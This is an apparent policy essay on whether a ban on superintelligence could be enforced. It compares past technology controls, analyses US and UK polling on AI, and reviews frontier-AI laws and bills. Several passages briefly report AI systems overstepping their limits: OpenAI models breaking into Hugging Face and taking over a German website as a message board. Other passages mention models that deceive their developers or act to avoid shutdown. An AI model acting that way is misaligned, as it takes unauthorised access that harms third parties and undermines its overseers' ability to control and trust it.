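AI also has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's replacements for CFCs. The best candidate is narrow AI for tasks such as drug discovery, which the MIRI draft would allow. Drago argues that governments can create a substitute where none exists, as they did by subsidising renewable energy until it could compete with coal. But narrow AI would not satisfy a company that wanted to automate nearly all human work, or a government that wanted a decisive military lead.

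### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every researcher complied.

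About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Experiments that looked harmless could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones would need sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

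This pause happened without public belief, since most people had never heard of the technique. Public alarm came later. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. None of the bills became law. Tests had suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe, there had been no accidents, and scientists lobbied hard against legislation. The National Institutes of Health began to loosen its rules substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

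The first known breach came in 1977, when money and prestige were at stake. Researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. By 1982, American patients could buy insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

The Asilomar pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked because it lasted only seven months, the few scientists involved depended on the same funders and on each other's good opinion, and no company yet had a product to protect. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI of at least six months was addressed to companies that already had customers and investors. Asilomar is a better precedent for a short moratorium with agreed conditions for restarting than for a ban.

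### Cloned and gene-edited children

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep called Dolly, many people thought a cloned human would soon follow. The physicist Richard Seed, who wanted to make one, wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, found the same confidence throughout *WIRED* magazine. Its February 2001 cover predicted that someone would clone a human within a year, but nobody is known to have done so.

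Revulsion at human cloning was widespread before most of the laws against it. In 2001, 88 per cent of Americans told Gallup that it was morally wrong. President Clinton had already stopped federal funding for it, and Britain and many other countries made it a crime. Despite the public's disapproval, the US Congress never did, because its members could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. No American laboratory cloned a person, even without a federal ban.

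Karpf's explanation is that scientists can't do this kind of work alone. A whole team would have had to deceive its university's ethics board, and each member would have risked dismissal for an experiment likely to fail, since it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. The ban was also easy to enforce because cloning was difficult, endangered the child, and offered little profit.

Editing an embryo's genes is easier, and in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the change on to their own children. A third edited child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and Chinese investigators said he had forged an ethical approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

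The court had to convict him of practising medicine illegally, because China had rules against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal offence. China created one in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The United States controls the practice less directly, through annual spending laws that Congress has used since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In a 2020 survey of policies in 106 countries, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited such pregnancies, five of those with exceptions, and none expressly allowed them.

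These prohibitions have largely survived into 2026, but investors are becoming more interested in embryo editing. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to research it, with backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The company said it would not try to produce a baby unless research showed the method to be safe. If the method works and parents want to buy it, the rules will have to withstand demand for a working product, which the ban on cloning has never had to do.

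He Jiankui's case also shows that a ban can succeed overall without stopping every attempt. Three children are known to have been born with edited genes, and the practice did not spread. He announced the experiment himself, so the authorities didn't have to discover it.

### Nuclear power

Voters forced some governments to abandon nuclear power, although it was a working industry. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent not to switch on a finished reactor. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany had planned a gradual exit since 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

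With nuclear power, public opposition clearly came before government action. It often began with local objections to one plant and grew into a national movement. At Bodega Bay in California, for example, a power company dropped its plans in 1964 after local objections. Once a government had decided, enforcement was simple because nobody can run a commercial reactor secretly.

Opponents could also hold back nuclear power without banning it. Korzekwa says safety rules made American plants about ten times more expensive to build, although other researchers also blame poor management and constantly changing designs. Because companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Limits on selling AI could slow its development in the same way, but companies can improve a model in their own data centres without releasing it.

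Countries that decided to give up nuclear power have found it harder to keep to that decision than to enforce it. When Germany's last reactors closed, energy prices had soared following Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and about 59 per cent of people in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the closure was a mistake. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and that year Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back. AI companies are adding to the demand for nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, so that its owner would restart it.

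The nuclear phase-outs were also national. Italy kept importing electricity from France, which generates most of its power in reactors, and China kept building new reactors. The world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2024. Opponents of a local reactor could still get what they wanted, because they mostly feared an accident nearby. But a national ban on superintelligence would not protect anyone if another country built it.

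### Alcohol prohibition

America's ban on alcohol had more formal support than any of these controls. In December 1917 the House of Representatives voted 282 to 128 for a constitutional amendment against making, selling and transporting alcohol, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. More than half the states had already passed their own prohibition laws. The national ban took effect in January 1920 and ended in December 1933, when the states ratified an amendment repealing it.

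Public support also came before Prohibition in the United States, but many supporters expected a milder law. They disliked saloons and spirits and thought beer would remain legal. The law Congress passed to enforce the Eighteenth Amendment covered any drink with more than 0.5 per cent alcohol. It did not forbid buying or drinking alcohol, so customers took little risk. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents for a country of more than 100 million people, and some agents took bribes.

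Prohibition reduced drinking, contrary to the usual story. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have estimated consumption from its effects. In 1991 Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel did this using deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It stayed at about that level immediately after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade.

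These estimates are uncertain. Drinking was already falling before 1920 because of state laws and wartime restrictions, and arrests depend on how hard the police are looking. In a later study, Angela Dills and Miron estimated that Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 per cent. The historian Jack Blocker is more positive about the policy, and points out that Americans' drinking didn't return to its earlier level until the 1970s.

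Prohibition therefore reduced drinking but did not stop it. A lasting fall of a third in drinking would be a major success for a public health campaign, but a similar reduction in work on superintelligence would not be enough for a ban.

Enforcement of Prohibition failed mainly because people could make alcohol almost anywhere and millions still wanted it. Distilling at home takes only sugar or grain, yeast and some pipe. When agents closed one supplier, the price rose, which gave others more reason to start. In the deterrence inequality, the chance of being caught was low, and enforcement raised the gain from breaking the law. The Depression then made legal alcohol attractive as a source of jobs and tax revenue.

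### Which of these does AI resemble?

| Technology | Who could produce it | Demand after the control | When public belief came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical plants | Mostly moved to substitutes | Before, in the United States | Nearly eliminated; one large breach found and cut |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Strong and growing | Not needed for the pause; alarm followed | Seven-month pause, then rules that soon loosened |
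| Cloned or edited children | Skilled teams with a clinic | Weak, possibly growing for editing | Before most laws | No known clones; three known edited children |
| Nuclear power | A few very large plants | Met by other sources of energy | Before | National phase-outs, some now reversed |
| Alcohol | Almost anyone | Strong, with no good substitute | Before, but faded | Less drinking, widespread evasion, repeal |

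The production of frontier AI now resembles that of nuclear power much more than that of alcohol. Carlsmith says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI's reliance on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives governments significant leverage. Data centres would still be harder to inspect than reactors, because inspectors can't tell from outside what a data centre is computing.

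This resemblance will weaken as training gets cheaper. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites the human brain as proof that human-level intelligence needs no more energy or data than one person uses. The first AI systems able to replace human workers will probably need far more, but later systems could eventually need as little or less, and policing AI would then be like searching for home stills.

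Demand for AI already looks more like demand for alcohol. More than a billion people use AI, and many would resent losing it. But a ban on superintelligence would let them keep the AI they have. It might feel to ordinary people more like the ban on cloning, because nobody has used a superintelligence yet and they wouldn't be losing something they enjoyed every week, as drinkers did in 1920. AI companies and their investors would feel it much more, because they have already spent enormous sums hoping to build more powerful systems.

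None of the successful controls had to overcome strong demand, the lack of a good substitute and military rivalry all at once. CFCs were in great demand but had substitutes, while hardly anyone wanted cloning, which had none. A lasting ban on superintelligence would have to work despite strong demand and the lack of a substitute, unless leaders came to see superintelligence as something that nobody could use.

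Maas lists three features that seem to have helped countries or institutions hold back from a technology without an international agreement: a long, uncertain development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that all three were absent or weaker for AI. The first two have not become more favourable to restraint since then, because AI companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, and several companies are competing. Of the three, only public aversion could change quickly.

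## What does the public believe about AI, and how firmly?

Maas found little public aversion to AI in 2022, but such aversion is now common in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. It found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

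Americans voted in the midterm elections a month later, and only 1 per cent of those the Republican firm Cygnal polled afterwards said AI had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Large majorities agree with campaigners when a pollster raises the subject, but very few people put AI first when they vote.

### What the main polls asked

The Future of Life Institute published a poll in October 2025 alongside its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, told respondents that its development was controversial, and had them rate possible benefits and risks before asking how such AI should be developed.

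The institute's headline result was that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates the two answers: 30 per cent said never, which amounts to a permanent ban, and 34 per cent said only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, which is something like a moratorium.

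Hardin reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This stretches the result, because the 95 per cent who did not want development "as quickly as possible" included about 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes and 16 per cent whose views Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous.

Some answers also suggest that people were not thinking hard. When Bryson Gillette asked whether the possible extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Many of them probably misread a confusing question or clicked through it, though a few may welcome extinction. The other five risks in the poll got nearly the same ratings.

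Several more polls followed in September 2026, when AI researchers were publicly warning of extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one by the firm Public First for *Politico*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar bill. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) covered another, by Bryson Gillette, just before the election. The June poll in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful on wording, because the institute put several versions of the choice to the same voters and published the exact questions.

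| Pollster and date | Sample (all American) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
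| AI Policy Institute, same poll | Same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
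| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |

(Apart from the quoted words, the questions are paraphrases.)

Public First also asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called the risk "almost certain", 20 per cent called it significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, 63 per cent in total. Only 48 per cent wanted a pause, so at least 15 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

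### Why the figures differ

People's answers vary most with the alternatives they are offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could control it. But only 21 per cent preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards, while 63 per cent preferred the same ban to no regulation.

Some of the 82 per cent probably agreed because people tend to agree with any statement that sounds reasonable. The ban was also stricter in one respect, since it covered all AI more powerful than today's systems, not just AI smarter than humans. And the question described standards that would stop AI from evading human control, so anyone who believed they would work had no reason to want a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to write such standards, a possibility the question did not mention. So the 66 per cent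 who chose standards may have been choosing safety without giving up more powerful AI, which may not be possible.

The institute found the same pattern with local data centres. Support for a ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no special AI rules, but support for an identically worded ban was only 38 per cent when the alternative came with safety rules and help for displaced workers.

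Answers also depend on whether a poll offers slowing down as an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. If a question offers only "pause" or "continue", people who would like to slow down have to pick one of those.

The 68 per cent support for the Sanders and Casar bill came from a question that combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who favoured only one had to answer yes or no to both. They may also have imagined a narrower law than the bill proposes. Common Dreams described superintelligence as AI able to surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, but Sanders and Casar also include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that AI companies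 already sell such systems. Still, 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independents and 63 per cent of Republicans were in favour.

Sponsors matter too, because they choose the questions and which results to headline. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation. But news organisations with no such aim found opinion leaning the same way, so the sponsors did not invent the public's unease, though they have more influence over how extreme it looks.

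People can also dislike the pace of AI without being pessimistic about its future. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, and 57 per cent said AI was moving too fast. Yet 44 per cent were optimistic about its future, while 41 per cent were pessimistic.

### Information, China and costs

ControlAI believes that ignorance is the main obstacle to a ban, and one of Bryson Gillette's results seems to support this. Among people who scored highly on its test of AI knowledge, 72 per cent wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was safe, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People worried about AI would be more likely to give those answers, so the test partly measured worry. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were more willing to leave development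 to technology companies.

Experiments are better evidence, because researchers randomly assign who gets the information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This supports the first step of ControlAI's plan. But the experiments measured concern shortly after people read a headline, not lasting support for a ban.

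Mentioning China seems to reduce support for caution less than politicians assume. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, just under half of adults thought competing with China was a highly important aim for AI policy, far fewer than wanted human control. TIME had earlier reported scepticism in both parties about racing China without regulation.

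None of these questions asked people to suppose that America stopped and China didn't. In the 1980s, majorities turned against the nuclear freeze when asked to suppose that America's rival wouldn't stop. The nearest test is a University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including that the treaty could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still favoured it. Superintelligence might be harder to give up, because people also expect it to cure diseases and make them richer.

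Pollsters have mostly asked about one cost of regulating AI, slower progress. Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) that 57 per cent of voters wanted more oversight even if it slowed AI progress. Its *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025) reports 80 per cent support for prioritising safety in a Gallup poll. Many people already think AI is moving too fast, so they would hardly see slower progress as a cost. A harder question would mention smaller pensions after a fall in technology shares, or a cancer drug that arrives ten years late.

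### How many people vote on it?

When pollsters ask Americans to name the most important issue, almost nobody chooses AI. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) polled 1,500 likely voters in contested districts in May, and 1 per cent named AI as the top priority for Congress. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) found that AI was the biggest issue for 1 per cent of voters and the second biggest for 3 per cent, while 46 per cent put the cost of living first or second. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that, on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

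Even people who expect AI to kill everyone mostly don't treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of those polled, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, while 25 per cent thought it likely but did not rank AI that highly.

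About 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but the difference is small. This is a problem for Miotti and colleagues' plan to campaign on extinction, because these voters already believed extinction was likely and the belief had hardly changed their priorities.

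They may not have meant it very seriously. Someone who expected AI to kill them would probably care more about it than about petrol prices. Or they may think extinction is far off, or that politicians can't prevent it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67 per cent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 per cent expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. A voter who thinks superhuman AI is coming whatever Congress does has little reason to choose a candidate based on AI policy.

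Polls that ask voters to name the most important issue can understate how much other issues influence their votes. A voter who cares most about prices may still reject a candidate who seems too close to AI companies, and a few such voters could decide a close race. AI is also part of other issues, such as jobs and electricity bills. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the 1,000 voters in a July survey worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

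Data centres are the clearest example. In November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres and related developments. Mills says voters complained about electricity, water and the environment, and some told focus groups that the buildings were "soulless". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities against building them nearby. These votes show that Americans will act against AI when it affects their own town and they can vote on it directly. But a company that loses a local vote can build and train the same model somewhere else.

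Voters who are worried about AI do not yet have an obvious party to support. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Democrats and Republicans were only one to five points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions, which makes an alliance across parties easier.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

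The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models became public in July 2026, and more disclosures and the researchers' warnings followed in August and September. If alarming events change public opinion, polls taken before and after that summer should differ.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 per cent of Americans held that view, almost the same as the 64 per cent AP-NORC found in October. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans' views of AI were becoming more negative even as more of them used it.

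The February and October figures come from different pollsters, and Pew recorded 16 per cent as not sure, so the comparison could hide a real change. Answers can also move by several points without any incident. In early May, 71 per cent told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents gave that answer to a similar question, so the overall figure must have been below 71 per cent.

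Surveys that repeat the same question allow a better comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,330 people in each of two surveys whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who said yes rose from 65 per cent in February and March to 68 per cent in June and July. With samples of that size, a three-point rise could easily be chance, and the second survey ended before most of the summer's news.

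Polls show no sign that AI became a more important issue to voters. It was the top issue for about 1 per cent in May and June, and it drove about 1 per cent of votes in November. The pollsters worded these questions differently, but a large rise would probably have shown. Jain thinks opinion could still move quickly once people feel the effects themselves, as it did when the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. That decision immediately affected millions of women, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face affected hardly anyone outside the industry. We can therefore infer little from the summer's events about how voters would react to a disaster that killed people.

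### Opinion outside the United States

British opinion looks similar. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI paid for the poll, so the cautions about sponsors apply too.

People in other countries are often less worried than Americans. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. The median across the 25 countries was 34 per cent.

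Pew did not include China, but a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries did. In China, 83 per cent of respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. These problems could explain part of the 44-point gap, but probably not all of it.

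The question was about products, and someone can enjoy a chatbot but still want to ban a machine that nobody could control, so the answers don't show what Chinese people think of superintelligence.

### Which conditions do the polls show to be met?

Of the eight conditions for belief to make a ban enforceable, opinion polls can test only some. They show fairly clearly that AI is not yet salient enough, and give weaker evidence on the others:

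| Condition on belief | What the polls show | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Majorities accept slower AI, but pollsters have seldom named a painful cost | Largely unmeasured |
| Salient | AI drove about 1 per cent of votes in November 2026 | Unmet |
| Commonly known | Majorities are public, but most people expect superhuman AI anyway | Mostly unmeasured |
| Held by decision-makers | Polls of the public don't cover judges, directors or engineers | Unmeasured |
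| Shared by rivals | People in China seem keen on AI products; their views on superintelligence are unclear | Unmeasured |
| Early enough | Majorities wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned by October 2025, but few vote on it | Partly met |
| Lasting | About the same share disliked the pace of AI in February and October 2026 | Too soon to tell |
| Aimed at something observable | People want AI to be "safe" and under control; locally, they vote against data centres | Mostly unmet |

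Politicians may already understand the public quite well. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters, and only 6 per cent included AI or data centres. The staff who left these out were right. A campaign could accurately tell legislators how many voters fear AI, but legislators know that these voters have so far chosen between candidates for other reasons.

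## Has public concern changed the law so far?

Few people base their vote on AI, but lawmakers have responded to worry about it. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has begun to apply its own. None of these laws forbids building a more capable system. Bills that would do so have appeared in Washington and London, but none of them has come close to passing. American officials made the most forceful intervention of 2026 when they cut off access to two of the strongest AI models overnight, though no public campaign had asked them to.

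### What binds developers now

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compare AI rules in America, Europe and China. These are the main Western laws on frontier models:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
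| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; test models; report serious incidents |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither sum would deter a company that expected to gain billions. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The Commission can also order a model off the European market. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a veto, but the company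 could still train and sell its models elsewhere.

Legislators in California and New York had first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and reduce the fines. Both states ended up with laws that require companies to describe a model's risks but not to withhold a risky model.

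The reporting duties also have gaps. Under California's SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death or injury, though the term also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. In May 2026, OpenAI's models took over a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI's officials knew weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Since nobody was hurt, a company could argue that the law didn't require it to report such an incident.

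SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Based on Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models appear to have fallen below that threshold. The European threshold is one-tenth as high.

Regulators have had little time to enforce the four laws. Two have not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI said it had complied. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws.

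### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than any of these laws. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

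The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, to stop companies before they reach superintelligence. These include the abilities to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The lawyer who criticised bans defined by their outcome wanted warning signs roughly like these.

Existing systems already show some of the abilities on the bill's list. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that Sanders and Casar themselves say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are listed. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Read literally, it would make people at every frontier company criminals on the day it took effect.

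The sponsors might not mind stopping frontier development, since they want to pause it anyway. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and a ban on possessing existing models is harder to defend than a ban on training new ones. The bill would be easier to defend if it set exact thresholds for each trait and gave companies time to remove the forbidden abilities. Without these changes, voters would have to give up products they already use, which the draft treaty by MIRI researchers avoids.

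Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement with China, asked for "a more measured approach". According to Common Dreams, a rival bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would only have a government agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

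The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would be easier to pass, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, because the present bill uses the term once without defining it.

### The British bill

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in Britain. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It would create new criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines the forbidden system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or evade human authorities. A prosecutor would have to prove that a system had this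 ability, probably without being able to demonstrate it safely.

At least 70 lawmakers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, Stan reports. But British governments control most of Parliament's time, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Parliament had listed the bill for its next debate on 13 November. On 19 November, the MP Ben Lake opened what *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the bill itself had apparently not been debated.

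Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended not legislating on the grounds that Britain has in effect banned superintelligence already. He told a party conference audience that the country lacks the data centres to build it and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that lawyers interviewed about this disagreed. One of them, John Buyers, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their material without permission, but the law doesn't forbid the training itself, and a company rich enough to buy licences could go ahead.

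Breese also describes a case showing that a purely national rule may achieve little. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of the claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### Why majorities have not produced a ban

Polls have found majorities for a ban in both countries, but neither legislature has passed one. American voters mostly preferred mandatory safety standards when a poll offered them, so the lack of binding federal standards is a clearer failure to follow public opinion than the lack of a ban. In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for such standards in a letter published by ARI (2026), which lobbies for AI safeguards. They wanted the government to set the rules, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to remain free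 to go further.

The main explanation is probably that AI has little effect on how people vote, so a legislator who ignores it risks losing very few votes. AI companies were disclosing one incident after another in early September, but the Senate was in recess until the 14th. Irwin found that elected representatives' minds were "elsewhere".

Legislators also have reason to be cautious because the AI industry may spend money to defeat them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. But the industry is divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more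 government oversight than President Trump wanted.

Companies have also shaped laws without blocking them. Illinois senators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5. Capitol News Illinois reports that industry lobbyists had urged states to adopt similar laws to create a "de facto" national standard. A company that expects some regulation may prefer one mild rule to many different ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a law serves worried voters or the companies.

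Opponents of stricter rules say such rules would hand the lead to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already regulates AI more strictly than America does. A Chinese company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before offering it to the public, and more than 700 models had been filed by the end of 2025. This refutes the claim that China has no rules and shows that checks before release need not cripple an industry. It doesn't show that China would limit development, since these rules apply to what companies offer the public, not to how powerful a model they train.

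They also argue that China cannot be racing as fast as it can, because it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after America agreed to sell them. That is weaker evidence, because a government planning for a long race might well give up good foreign chips now to build its own chip industry.

President Trump's opposition makes a federal ban very unlikely while he is in office, because overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress. His opposition has been less effective against the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York and Illinois enacted theirs anyway. Legislators may find it easier to protect existing safeguards than to create new ones.

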